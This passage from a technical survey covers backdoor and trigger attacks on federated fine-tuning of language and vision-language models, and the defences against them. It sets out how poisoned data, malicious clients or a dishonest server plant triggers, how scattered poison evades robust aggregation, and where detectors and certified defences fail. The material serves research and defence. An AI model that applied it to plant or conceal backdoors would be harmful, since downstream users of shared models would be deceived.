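To plant a trigger, an attacker adds training pairs in which the instruction contains the trigger and the answer shows the behaviour the attacker wants. Liu and colleagues did this in centralised training with two adapters, one for coding and one for mathematics. The poisoned pairs amounted to 1% to 2% of each adapter's ordinary training data. When asked about OpenAI, the coding adapter mentioned Amazon in 85% of its answers and the mathematics adapter in 92.5%. Neither adapter's benchmark scores changed much.

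In a federation, averaging dilutes the attacker's work, and a LoRA adapter can make the dilution worse because the server averages the matrices $A$ and $B$ separately. At the start of training, $B$ is zero and every client has the same random $A$. Suppose one attacker among ten clients changes $A$ by $\Delta A$ and $B$ by $\Delta B$, while the other nine change nothing. The attacker's own adapter then applies $\Delta B\,(A + \Delta A)$ to each input, but the averaged one applies

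$$\frac{1}{10}\,\Delta B\, A + \frac{1}{100}\,\Delta B\, \Delta A$$

The part that depends on changes to both matrices shrinks to a hundredth instead of a tenth. The attacker can make up for this reduction in later rounds, since it then starts from an adapter that already contains some of its earlier changes.

Success is also harder to measure than when a model outputs labels. A researcher has to look for a keyword or ask another model to judge the answer, and then check that the trigger caused it. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows why this check matters. Some of its malicious clients planted triggers meant to make Llama-2 comply with harmful requests. The model complied with 43% to 57% of requests with the trigger, but also with 40% to 47% of those without it. The poisoned training had mostly weakened the model's safety in general. An attacker may want that result, and *Emerging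 Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) achieved it without a trigger, using malicious clients that trained on unsafe answers.

### Where an adapter can store a trigger

The rare-word attack from the previous section changed only the embeddings of words such as "cf", which honest clients did not change. LoRA fine-tuning normally keeps the embeddings fixed for all clients, so the attacker can't change them and has to train the adapter to respond to the existing embedding of "cf".

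The adapter's effect on an input $x$ is a sum with one term for each row $a_k$ of $A$ and the matching column $b_k$ of $B$:

$$BAx = \sum_{k=1}^{r} (a_k^{\top} x)\, b_k$$

The row $a_k$ can act as a detector, with the column $b_k$ as the response. Suppose the model's representation of triggered text has a 1 in some position where ordinary text has a 0. If $a_k$ has a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere, the adapter adds $b_k$ for triggered text and nothing for ordinary text.

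Whether honest training would erase such a detector depends on how much ordinary text overlaps with the trigger. An honest text changes $b_k$ in proportion to $a_k^{\top} x$, and changes each entry of $a_k$ in proportion to the same entry of $x$. If ordinary text has a 0 in the trigger's position, the detector and its response are as safe from being overwritten as a rare word's embedding. If ordinary text has 0.1 there, each honest example changes the response about a tenth as strongly as a triggered one would, and there are far more honest examples. The adapter also has little room to keep the trigger separate from ordinary text, because with a rank of 4, the attacker and every honest task share only four rows and four columns for each adapted matrix.

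Liu and colleagues looked for the association by removing one part of a poisoned mathematics adapter at a time, both for the attack that inserted "Amazon" and for another that made answers about Joe Biden negative. Attention moves information between words. Its query and key matrices determine which words to draw on, and its value and output matrices determine what to pass along. The feed-forward layers then process each position separately.

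| Part removed | Answers with "Amazon" | Positivity of answers about Biden (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 31.8 |
| Query | 95.0% | 32.6 |
| Key | 90.0% | 29.7 |
| Value | 75.0% | 63.3 |
| Output | 82.5% | 58.7 |
| Feed-forward | 35.0% | 68.7 |

With a clean adapter, the positivity score was 76.2. Liu and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward part matters most, which fits the "Amazon" attack well. For the Biden attack, removing the value matrices worked nearly as well as removing the feed-forward part. Removing the feed-forward part left the adapter's mathematics score intact, but only because this adapter evidently did not need that part for its main task.

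Earlier work on models with trainable embeddings also points to feed-forward layers. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) found that the first feed-forward layer contributed most to the backdoor in a toy model with 338,000 weights. Changes to the trigger words' embeddings also mattered, but an adapter can't make those changes.

A trigger may not need new circuits if the model already has the behaviour the attacker wants. Two studies examined models with 1 and 8 billion weights in which phrases planted during pretraining cause a switch from English to French or German. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the attention heads that carry the trigger overlap with those the model normally uses to represent the output language. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) separated the model's internal activity into many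 small features. Some features in the attention and feed-forward layers detected the trigger almost perfectly, but removing them rarely stopped the switch. Removing features from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, reduced the rate of switching to French by up to 79 percentage points.

If other triggers work the same way, an adapter only has to connect the trigger to an ability already in the fixed weights, and a few rows and columns might be enough. But these backdoors came from pretraining all the weights, so the studies don't show what an adapter learns or what remains after averaging.

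### Poison in honest clients' data

A shared model can acquire a backdoor even if every client in the federation is honest. Organisations often fine-tune on public datasets, crowd-sourced answers or conversations with their users, and outsiders can contribute to all of these. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) studied what happens when honest clients unknowingly train on such data when some examples carry a trigger.

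Zhao and colleagues simulated ten clients with data from the same distribution. The clients fine-tuned Llama-2-7B or Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama, for 100 rounds with rank-4 adapters. They trained on TriviaQA and SimpleQuestions, two collections of factual questions. The researchers inserted a trigger into some questions and replaced their answers with the attacker's target. One trigger was the ordinary word "Firstly", and the other used the rare tokens "cf", "mn", "bb" and "tq". The table gives the results when 10% of the examples were poisoned and scattered throughout the training data.

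| Data | Trigger | Vicuna: clean accuracy | Vicuna: attack success | Llama-2: clean accuracy | Llama-2: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | "Firstly" | 47.4% | 94.5% | 45.7% | 99.5% |
| TriviaQA | Rare tokens | 46.8% | 95.1% | 44.4% | 98.2% |
| SimpleQuestions | "Firstly" | 30.5% | 98.5% | 30.2% | 95.2% |
| SimpleQuestions | Rare tokens | 30.9% | 98.1% | 30.0% | 92.8% |

These accuracies come without a baseline from an unpoisoned model. The evidence that the poison does little other damage is that accuracy fell only slightly across runs as the amount of poison increased.

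The ordinary word "Firstly" worked as well as the rare tokens, although common words made poor triggers in the previous section unless the attacker took special care. This is partly because the poison is present in every round. "Firstly" is also probably rare in this data, since trivia questions seldom contain it. A federation whose users often write "Firstly" would be a harder test.

### Concentrated and scattered poison

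Zhao and colleagues also varied how many clients held poisoned data. They conclude that the danger grows as poisoned data spreads to more clients, but in this experiment they kept the poisoned share of each affected client's data at 10%, so the total amount of poisoned data grew too. Calculating that total for ten clients of equal size allows a fairer comparison.

| Clients with poison | Poison in each of them | Poison in all the data | Attack success |
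|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1% | Below 1% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% | 4% | Above 60% |
| 10 of 10 | 2% | 2% | Above 70% |
| 10 of 10 | 6% | 6% | About 95% |

Two per cent poisoning spread over all ten clients worked roughly as well as 4% confined to four of them, so spreading the poisoned examples seems to make each one more effective. One plausible reason is that once a client's copy of the model responds to the trigger, the loss on further poisoned examples is small and they hardly change the weights. To settle whether spreading helps, the experiment would have to hold the total number of poisoned examples constant.

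Scattering the attacker's examples across clients also changes what the server receives. For example, instead of one client's update that moves a weight by +1, the server might receive updates from ten clients that each move it by +0.1.

| Poison | What the clients send | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one client | +1 from one, 0 from nine | +0.1 | 0 |
| In all ten clients | +0.1 from each | +0.1 | +0.1 |

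The mean is the same whether the attack is concentrated or scattered across all clients. The median removes the concentrated attack but not the scattered one, because every client in the scattered attack sends the same small change and none stands out.

Zhao and colleagues describe this in terms of signal processing. Honest clients' updates vary for many reasons, and averaging cancels much of that variation, but it doesn't cancel a shift that all affected clients share. If each of ten clients has a shared shift of 1 and random variation of about 5, the average still has a shift of 1, but its variation is only about 1.6.

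To measure the effect, they subtract the average update of the clean clients from that of the affected clients and treat the result as the direction of the backdoor, written $\hat{v}$ at length 1. They then split the global update $\Delta$ into the part along $\hat{v}$ and the rest, and define the backdoor signal-to-noise ratio as

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert \text{Proj}_{\hat{v}}(\Delta) \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta - \text{Proj}_{\hat{v}}(\Delta) \rVert^2}$$

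In their experiments, the ratio rose quickly in the early rounds, peaked and then slowly declined. Their explanation is that poisoned examples produce large gradients until the model has learned the trigger, after which the affected clients' updates look much like those of other clients. The peak came earlier when more clients had poisoned examples. A defence that starts inspecting updates only late in training may therefore detect little difference between affected clients and the rest.

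The ratio is less useful as a measure of danger. Zhao and colleagues predict that it grows in proportion to the share of affected clients until half are affected, and they report a nearly linear relationship. But the ratio is defined using squared lengths, so if the clients' updates were simply averaged, it would grow with the square of that share. Suppose every client's ordinary update has length 10, and affected clients add a push of length 2 at a right angle to it. With two affected clients in ten, the global update contains a push of 0.4 and the ratio is 0.0016. With four, the push doubles to 0.8, but the ratio quadruples to 0.0064. The measured ratio must therefore reflect something else as well. One possible explanation is that affected clients also learn from fewer clean examples, so the difference between the two groups is partly due to less ordinary training.

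Once more than half of the clients have poisoned data, the ratio falls even though the attack becomes stronger. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking group of clean clients, which makes the backdoor's direction hard to estimate. If every client has poisoned data, as in their main experiment, the ratio cannot be calculated because there is no clean group. Calculating it also requires knowing which clients are affected, so an operator could not use it to find them.

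The paper's results are more mixed than its abstract, which describes existing defences as fundamentally ineffective against scattered poison. Krum (a simpler version of Multi-Krum) and FreqFed (which looks for unusual frequency patterns in updates) both kept attack success near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. They lowered accuracy by 1% to 2% on average, and both failed once most clients were affected. A third defence, FoundationFL, did not stop the attack even when only a minority of clients were affected.

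Other federated experiments support both routes but don't compare them directly. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported 91% to 99.8% success on a further set of questions with poison in 10% of each client's data, though the two papers share their first two authors and much of their method. With poison concentrated in up to four malicious clients out of ten, Chen and colleagues measured 7% to 92% success when the target was a refusal or a negative answer. *Ghost in the Cloud* (ICLR 2026), a study of geographically distributed training, found that a single malicious participant could plant a trigger in the shared model with 80% success.

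Unlike an honest client with bad data, a malicious client can poison far more than 10% of its examples, enlarge its updates or choose when to send them. Zhao and colleagues' clients all train honestly, so the attack's failure with one affected client in ten shows only that modest contamination at a single organisation may do little, not that a federation can tolerate a dishonest member.

Spreading poisoned examples across clients weakens the objection that attackers could never control enough of them. If ten organisations hold 10,000 examples each, 2% of the total is 2,000 examples. An attacker who gets those into a public dataset that all ten download does not need to break into anything. Smaller amounts can fail, however. The pretraining data for the Apertus models included 50 conversations, each repeated twice, with a trigger meant to produce answers in German, but Antoun and colleagues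 found no reliable effect in early tests.

### A server that adds advertising

The server is in a better position to attack than any client, because it hands out the final model and no honest update comes afterwards to dilute its changes. But it lacks the clients' data. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (June 2026), Zhu, Dai and colleagues asked whether a dishonest server could plant a convincing backdoor without that data. In their main example, the model answers medical questions normally unless the user also asks for a clinic, in which case it works a recommendation for one particular clinic into its advice.

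The server had no access to the clients' texts, but the clients' updates contained enough information about those texts for the attack to succeed. Zhu and colleagues used questions on medicine, mental health and law, usually with four clients. The table shows how often the advertisement appeared in answers to triggered questions across the datasets.

| Model | All weights trained | LoRA, rank 1,024 | LoRA, rank 512 |
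|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95–100% | 88–100% | 72–75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75–100% | 76–100% | 92–95% |

The rank-512 figures cover only two of the datasets. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a smaller adapter has less capacity to learn the backdoor, which fits the Llama results but not the Qwen ones.

Tampering made ordinary answers only slightly worse. On one medical dataset, a judge model rated the untampered Llama model's answers at 7.7 out of 10, and the tampered models' answers at 7.0 to 7.4 when the trigger was absent. Answers with the advertisement scored about 6, mainly because the judge marked them down for bias. Users who asked for a clinic in different words still received the advertisement 84% to 92% of the time. Because patients phrase their questions differently, this rate matters more for the trigger's reach than the success rate for the exact phrase.

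Secure aggregation left the success rate at 98% or higher. With only a few clients, the sum of their updates can still reveal a lot about the data.

A dishonest server hardly needs such a sophisticated attack. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it could edit the model directly or, if it runs the service, add hidden instructions to users' prompts. Their result matters mostly for clients who download the finished model and run it themselves. They might have assumed that a server could not tailor a backdoor to their data without having access to that data.

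As a simple remedy, these clients can also train the model a little further on their own data before using it. Zhu and colleagues tested this on the Llama model for one medical dataset, training all the model's weights. Each step used five question-and-answer pairs.

| Further training steps | Pairs used | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 5 | 25 | 87% |
| 10 | 50 | 85% |
| 20 | 100 | 80% |
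| 40 | 200 | 42% |
| 60 | 300 | 15% |
| 100 | 500 | 8% |

The first hundred pairs made little difference, and most of the effect came between steps 20 and 60. A client who stopped early would have kept most of the backdoor.

The trigger here was an everyday request rather than a rare token, and Zhu and colleagues think this is why ordinary training gradually removed its effect. Their explanation fits the difference between common and rare words in the previous section, but they did not repeat the test with a rare token. The result may not hold for clients who train only an adapter, because they would change far fewer weights. If the server keeps sending out new versions of the model, each one could bring the advertisement back.

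### Does it help to optimise the trigger first?

All these attackers chose their triggers by hand. A more careful attacker might first search for tokens that already push the model toward the output they want, then train the model on them.

In centralised training, researchers have combined searching for triggers with planting them. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on instruction tuning that uses gradients to shortlist tokens and then runs the model to choose among them. Another attack, ATBA, optimises its triggers while transferring a backdoor from a small language model to a larger one. The survey groups these attacks with GCG, the search algorithm that Liang and colleagues adapted, although GCG finds triggers without influencing training. GCG's success rates are therefore not evidence of whether a search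 makes planting easier.

The clearest evidence that optimised triggers work in federated learning still comes from the image experiments in *BackFed*, where they did far better than a fixed patch. But those attackers could adjust the patch by arbitrarily small amounts, which is impossible with tokens.

For scattered poison at the 10% level, optimisation could hardly help, because "Firstly" and the rare tokens already succeeded more than 92% of the time. It could matter much more where ordinary triggers fail, for instance when a single client in ten has modest contamination. A useful experiment would plant an optimised trigger and a hand-picked one using the same small number of examples. It would need to measure how often each worked before any poisoned training, and keep testing both for some rounds after the poisoning stopped. A trigger that exploits a weakness in the fixed base model might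 last longer, since no client changes those weights, but a search may equally pick tokens whose effect disappears as the adapter develops.

### Small models and old ones

Zhao, Chen, Zhu and their colleagues all tested open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Llama-2, Vicuna and the original Mistral-7B date from 2023 and are several generations old. The most recent model tested, Qwen3-8B, is from 2025.

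Even models of the same size differed widely. When Chen and colleagues used the same five attacks to make answers negative, success rates ranged from 44% to 92% on Llama-2 and from 7% to 38% on Mistral-7B. Size alone is a poor predictor of how vulnerable a newer and much larger model would be. Greater capacity could help a trigger persist despite training by honest clients, as Choe and colleagues suggested for GPT-2. A more capable model might also learn its task in fewer rounds, leaving a malicious client fewer chances to take part, but the model might also learn the trigger faster.

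The experiments covered here also do not show whether a smaller adapter would make a trigger harder to plant, because none of them tested one model across the full range of adapter ranks, from 4 to 1,024. Zhao and colleagues trained at rank 4, and Chen and colleagues used rank 32, with about 17 million trainable weights on Llama-2. Zhu and colleagues found ranks of 256 or less hard to train in their set-up and concentrated on 512 and 1,024.

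## Can a shared prompt carry the attack?

A soft prompt is far smaller than a LoRA adapter. In a model like BERT, where each embedding has 768 numbers, a prompt of 20 vectors contains 15,360 numbers, less than a thousandth of the 17 million trainable weights that Chen and colleagues used on Llama-2. If a federation trains only a soft prompt, a malicious client can influence only those numbers. Attackers have still planted triggers through soft prompts in image classifiers, but an early attempt on text failed.

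A soft prompt is part of the model, and every user's copy places it before every text, whereas a trigger is part of the input, and someone adds it only to the texts they want to attack. Training a soft prompt resembles searching for a trigger, since the goal in both cases is an addition that lowers the average loss over many inputs while the weights stay fixed. But a soft prompt that pushed every text towards the attacker's label would ruin clean accuracy, and the operator would notice, so the attacker needs one that works normally unless the text also contains the trigger.

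### How a fixed model can respond to a poisoned prompt

In a transformer's attention layers, position $i$ in the text has a query $q_i$, and every position $j$ has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The better a key matches the query, the more of its value position $i$ takes in. Suppose the soft prompt is a single vector $p$, which the fixed matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn into a key and a value. If $o_i$ is the layer's output at position $i$ without the prompt, the output with the prompt is

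$$o_i' = (1-\alpha_i)\,o_i + \alpha_i W_V p, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{q_i^{\top} W_K p}}{e^{q_i^{\top} W_K p} + S_i}$$

where $S_i$ is the sum of $e^{q_i^{\top} k_j}$ over the text's own tokens. An attacker can use this as follows:

1. The malicious client adds the trigger word to some of its texts, gives them the label it wants, and trains $p$ on these and on clean texts.
2. Training moves $p$ until its key matches the trigger word's query but not the queries of ordinary words.
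3. When a text contains the trigger, $\alpha_i$ is large at that position, so the output there consists mostly of $W_V p$.
4. Later layers pass this on to the position where the model makes its prediction, which shifts towards the attacker's label.

For example, suppose $S_i$ is 20 and the match $q_i^{\top} W_K p$ is 0 for ordinary words and 5 for the trigger. Then $\alpha_i$ is about 5% at ordinary words and 88% at the trigger, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

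The same example shows how much averaging can weaken the attack. If nine honest clients leave $p$ at zero, the averaged vector is a tenth of the attacker's. The match with the trigger falls from 5 to 0.5, which cuts $\alpha_i$ from 88% to 8%, and the value $W_V p$ also shrinks to a tenth. Together, these changes make the trigger's effect more than 100 times weaker. As with a LoRA adapter, the attacker can build on what remains in later rounds. But a single prompt vector determines both how the trigger is detected and what effect it has, whereas an adapter has separate parameters for each.

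### The test on text

*FedPrompt* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2022) tried a simple version of this attack on BERT, RoBERTa and T5, three language models from 2018 to 2020. Ten clients trained a 20-vector prompt on one of eight text classification tasks, including sentiment, offensive language, spam and sentence pairs. All ten took part in each of 20 rounds. One malicious client poisoned all its training data by adding a trigger word and changing the labels, but otherwise followed the normal training procedure.

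The table gives results for BERT when the clients had equal amounts of data. The success rates without an attack show how often the model gives triggered texts the attacker's label anyway.

| Task | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, attack | Attack success, no attack | Attack success, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.2% | 89.1% | 12.4% | 13.3% |
| Offensive language (OffensEval) | 82.6% | 80.9% | 9.8% | 10.1% |
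| Spam (Enron) | 97.6% | 97.4% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Questions and answers (QNLI) | 83.4% | 84.5% | 28.4% | 29.4% |

Across all 48 combinations of model, task and division of the data, the attack raised the success rate by at most 5.8 percentage points, and the rate fell in 15 of them.

The prompt was large enough to hold the backdoor. On film reviews with BERT, the malicious client's own copy gave the attacker's label for every triggered text after one round of local training, but the backdoor disappeared when the server averaged the prompts. Experiments outside federated learning also show that a soft prompt can hold a backdoor. *PoisonPrompt* (2023) trains the prompt on its ordinary task and the backdoor together, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on six datasets and three language models.

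Zhao and colleagues say their experiments prove that *FedPrompt* is robust, but they tested only a weak attacker, which changed its training data. They acknowledge that a malicious client can do much more. Their attacker did not enlarge its update, choose a trigger to suit the model, or work with other clients.

### Attacks through images

Three later studies attack CLIP, a model from OpenAI that has one encoder for images and another for text. To classify a photograph, CLIP turns it into a vector and compares it with the vector of a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for each possible class. In the most common form of federated prompt tuning for CLIP, clients replace "a photo of a" with trainable vectors $P$ and keep both encoders fixed. If $f$ is the image encoder and $g$ the text encoder, an image $x$ with a trigger $\tau$ gets this score for class $c$:

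$$\cos\big(f(x+\tau),\; g(P, c)\big)$$

The prompt and the image go through separate encoders, and only the resulting vectors are compared, so the prompt cannot detect the trigger as it could in the text example. The trigger has to move the image's vector towards the target class, and the poisoned prompt can make the match easier by moving the text vectors.

In *BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), malicious clients adjusted the prompt and the trigger in turn. The trigger was faint noise over the whole image that changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. After each round, the malicious clients privately averaged their noise patterns so that they all promoted the same trigger. With data evenly distributed across clients, the attack succeeded 63% to 97% of the time across eight image datasets and two versions of CLIP, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.6 percentage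 points. In separate runs with 10% to 40% malicious clients, the success rate usually approached 100% once more than 20% of clients were malicious.

In *SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025), a quarter of the clients were malicious and again used faint noise, but each optimised its own pattern. This attack was less reliable, succeeding 94% of the time on pictures of aircraft, 42% on flowers and 16% on pets, possibly because separate triggers pull the shared prompt in different directions. The two studies differ in other ways too, however.

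*ShadowFPT* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) needed only one malicious client out of 20. Before the federation starts, the attacker optimises a small square patch against the public CLIP model, so that images with the patch resemble the target class in both the encoder's output and its intermediate layers. In each round, the attacker adjusts the patch to the latest shared prompt, trains its own prompt on clean and triggered images, and uploads only that prompt.

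| Study | Malicious clients | Trigger | Attack success | Clean accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 10–40% where varied, in a federation of 20 | Shared noise | 63–97% | 31–97% |
| Khan and colleagues | 25%, apparently 2 of 8 | Separate noise patterns | 16–94% | 33–94% |
| Zhai and colleagues | 1 of 20 | Optimised patch | 90–100% | 61–92% |

Clean accuracy varies widely mostly because some datasets are harder than others. The figures from Zhai and colleagues are means over nine aggregation and defence rules, while the other two rows use plain averaging as the aggregation rule. The Zhai figures also cover prompts inside the image encoder, which can interact with the trigger directly.

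Much of the *ShadowFPT* attack's success comes from its optimised trigger patch. On Caltech101, a set of photographs of everyday objects, the patch succeeded 49.8% of the time even when no client trained on it. Adding the poisoned prompt raised this to 90.4%. Anyone who could download CLIP and optimise a patch could therefore have achieved more than half of the final success rate. The poisoned prompt mattered most under strict aggregation rules such as Krum, where it raised success from 25% to 85%.

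### Inspecting updates or images

Splitting the attack between trigger and prompt also makes it harder to detect. The trigger patch has most of the effect, so the prompt needs to change very little. When Zhai and colleagues plotted the clients' prompts, the malicious one was close to the centre of the honest ones, while those from older attacks were separate from them. FLAME, a defence that groups similar updates, clips them and adds noise, cut the success rate of Khan and colleagues' attack to between 3% and 16%, but *ShadowFPT* still succeeded 98% of the time.

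Zhang and colleagues found that some defences stopped their attack only by preventing most of the learning. FoolsGold, which reduces the influence of clients that send similar updates, cut attack success to 0.4% on satellite images with one version of CLIP. But accuracy fell to 32%, below the 37.5% that the same model achieved without training.

Khan and colleagues' defence, also named *SABRE-FL*, looks for the trigger's effect on images rather than for unusual prompts. The server first trains a small detector on CLIP's vectors for clean and triggered images from a public dataset. During federated training, clients send the vectors of their own training images along with their prompts, and the server leaves out the clients with the most vectors flagged by the detector. On five datasets, this reduced attack success to between 1% and 8% and hardly affected clean accuracy.

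The defence relies on malicious clients submitting vectors from their poisoned images. A client that controls its own software could train on poisoned images but send vectors from clean ones. Khan and colleagues did not test this attack. The defence also requires clients to reveal more about their data than ordinary prompt tuning does. Khan and colleagues argue that the vectors leak little because the encoder never trains on private images, but they accept that the risk remains.

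The server also has to assume how many clients are malicious. On a texture dataset, the attack succeeded 11% of the time when the server missed one attacker and 26% when it missed four. The defence failed more seriously when the data was divided very unevenly among clients. With the most uneven division that Khan and colleagues tried on aircraft pictures, the attack succeeded 81% of the time without the defence and 90% with it.

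Zhai and colleagues did not test *ShadowFPT* against this detector. Such a test would be useful because their attack strongly changes the image vectors that the detector examines. However, Khan and colleagues trained the detector on faint noise, so it might not recognise a patch.

### What carries over to text

Some steps of the CLIP attacks would work just as well on text. Every client has the same fixed model, so an attacker can search it for a trigger before joining. The attacker also receives each new version of the shared prompt and can adjust the trigger to it. If the trigger already pushes the model towards the target label, the attacker needs to alter the prompt less, which should make the poisoning harder to spot.

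The search for such a strong trigger may not carry over from images to text, because an attacker can adjust pixels by tiny amounts but not tokens. *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (2024) argues that this difference stops backdoor attacks on text prompts from working directly on image prompts. For the same reason, it isn't safe to assume that an attack on images will work on text. An added word is also easier for a person to see than faint image noise, which is almost invisible.

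Xu and colleagues showed that triggers found on the original RoBERTa can work after prompt-based fine-tuning, so a text attack could plausibly start from such a trigger. A text version of *SABRE-FL* is harder to judge, because the detector would have to distinguish the change a trigger word makes to the vector representing a text from the change any other word makes.

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to try a text-only trigger attack on federated prompt tuning. The nearest recent experiments, by Chen and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, train adapters or whole language models. The most useful next test would repeat the *FedPrompt* experiment with trigger tokens optimised against the fixed model. It would also measure how often those tokens work with an honestly trained prompt, as Zhai and colleagues did for their patch.

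### Does a smaller prompt leave less room?

In *FedPrompt*, the malicious client easily fitted a backdoor into its own soft prompt, even though a soft prompt has so few parameters. The ordinary task may not need them all. On film reviews, BERT reached 87.1% accuracy with a single prompt vector and only 90.2% with 20.

A soft prompt gives both the attacker and honest clients influence over every input, because the model always uses all of its numbers. That influence could make the prompt an especially good target, but honest clients keep changing the same numbers that store the backdoor. Yoo and Kwak's rare-word attack lasted because honest clients never changed the embeddings it used, and a soft prompt has no such unused part. A crude change to the prompt would also affect ordinary inputs and reduce clean accuracy.

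The trigger's own effect on the model seems to matter more than the number of trainable parameters. Zhai and colleagues also tried older attacks on CLIP's text prompts, including a plain patch like those in early backdoor research. On Caltech101, the best of these older attacks averaged 19.8% success across the nine rules. *ShadowFPT* trained the same kind of prompt and succeeded 90.4% of the time. The failure of an arbitrary trigger word in *FedPrompt* is therefore little evidence that an optimised one would fail.

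Honest clients also have little power to repair the underlying model when they train so few numbers. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) used centralised training to tune a soft prompt for a language model that already contained a planted trigger. The trigger still worked 99% of the time. A federation that downloads such a model and trains only a prompt may have a backdoor from the first round, even if all its clients are honest.

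## Do defences against input-specific attacks cover universal triggers?

A defence against input-specific attacks also covers universal triggers if it withstands every change of the kind that the trigger makes. An attacker who tailors a change to one text could always choose the universal trigger, so the best tailored change does at least as much damage to that text. Let $S$ be the set of changes open to the attacker, $x \oplus s$ the text $x$ after change $s$, and $\ell$ the loss on the correct label $y$, which the attacker now wants to raise. Then

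$$\max_{s \in S}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y, f(x \oplus s))\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{s \in S}\, \ell(y, f(x \oplus s))\Big]$$

The best universal change does no more damage than the best changes tailored to each input, so a defence that keeps the damage from tailored changes low also keeps the damage from universal ones low.

Few text defences manage this for inserted words. Many cover only a narrower set of changes, and the tailored attacks used for testing can do far less than the maximum damage. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, attacked a centrally trained network that labels film reviews, changing at most two words per text. Three tailored attacks, which mostly replace or misspell existing words, left its accuracy between 26% and 92%. A two-word universal trigger cut it to less than 3%. Even after an automatic check for changes in meaning removed many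 of the triggered texts, accuracy was only 28% to 30%. An operator who tested only with tailored attacks would have badly underestimated the danger.

### What the defences assume

Defences against input-specific attacks usually assume that the attacker makes only a small change, such as a slight shift in each pixel of an image. For text, the change may be limited to a few replaced words or a short distance between the old and new embeddings. A universal trigger is short, but it can strongly affect the model because the attacker has either searched for it or trained the model to respond to it.

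These defences also assume that nobody tampered with the training. Planted triggers violate this assumption, while found triggers satisfy it by definition. A mathematical guarantee calculated from the finished weights doesn't need the assumption, because it describes how that model behaves, including any backdoor behaviour.

Adversarial training also assumes that later attacks will resemble the ones in training. A model that has learned to resist slight changes to embeddings hasn't necessarily learned to ignore three extra words. Training on triggers from a similar search narrows this gap for found triggers. For planted triggers, adversarial training would require honest clients to come across the attacker's phrase or something close to it, while the malicious client keeps training the model to respond to it.

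### Guarantees for changed and inserted words

A certified defence comes with a proof that the model's answer stays the same for every change to the input within a stated limit. The limit may be a maximum distance that each word's embedding can move, or a maximum number of replaced words.

An inserted word fits neither limit. Inserting "zoning" before "a subtle film" adds a position and moves each original word one place to the right, so every position now holds a different word. A guarantee for two replaced words therefore need not cover even one word inserted at the front.

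The guarantee applies if the trigger replaces existing words and the guarantee covers any replacement, not just synonyms. It can also apply to words added at the end if the system pads every text to a fixed length with blank tokens and the guarantee treats those blanks as replaceable words.

An embedding guarantee can cover an insertion if it limits the movement of the whole text's representation. Take a simple classifier that averages the embeddings of a text's $n$ words to get a vector $h$. If the attacker inserts $r$ words whose average embedding is $t$, the vector moves by

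$$\frac{r}{n+r}\,(t-h)$$

Suppose $t$ and $h$ are 10 apart and the guarantee holds for movements of up to 0.5. Three inserted words move a 20-word review by 1.3, which exceeds that limit, but a 200-word review by only 0.15. Long texts offer less protection in a transformer, because attention can give a trigger much more weight than the other words.

Universal triggers don't need a guarantee of their own. A proof that covers every insertion of up to five tokens also covers universal triggers within that limit, whether the attacker found or planted them, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker arrived at them. The proof doesn't cover longer triggers, such as the eight-word phrase about the accident and the empty windows.

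Erase-and-check gives a guarantee of this kind for harmful requests. The defender takes a checker that detects such requests and runs it on the text and on every version with a block of up to $L$ consecutive tokens removed. The system refuses if the checker flags any version. If an attacker hides a harmful request from the checker by inserting a block of at most $L$ tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request, which the checker detects. A text of 100 tokens with $L = 10$ takes 956 checks, and each is another chance to refuse a harmless request by mistake.

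Random masking is less demanding. The defender makes many copies of a text, hides a random selection of words in each, and takes the majority answer. Lou, Liang and colleagues explain in *CR-UTP* (2024) that this works better against tailored attacks than against universal triggers. A tailored change depends on the text around it, so hiding almost any word may disrupt it, but a universal trigger works in any text, so the mask has to hide the trigger itself.

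Suppose the mask hides each word with probability $p$, and a single visible trigger word is enough for the attack to succeed. Most copies are then free of a trigger of $r$ words only if

$$p^{\,r} > 0.5$$

This means hiding more than 50% of the words for a one-word trigger, 71% for two words and 79% for three. At 79%, a 20-word review has about four words left. In practice the rate must be higher, because the model will misclassify some of the copies with the trigger hidden.

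Lou and colleagues found that universal triggers succeeded about 96% of the time at a low masking rate. Raising the rate from 30% to 80% reduced attack success by only about 6%, but it reduced accuracy by about 35%. Their defence searches for instructions that help the model classify heavily masked text, and lets several of these instructions vote. Compared with earlier methods, this raised certified accuracy by about 15% and lowered attack success by about 35%. The attack success result covers only the attacks tested, so a stronger trigger might succeed more often.

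### Training against tailored and shared changes

Ordinary adversarial training finds the worst change for each input, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the resulting loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{s \in S}\, \ell(y, f_\theta(x \oplus s))\Big]$$

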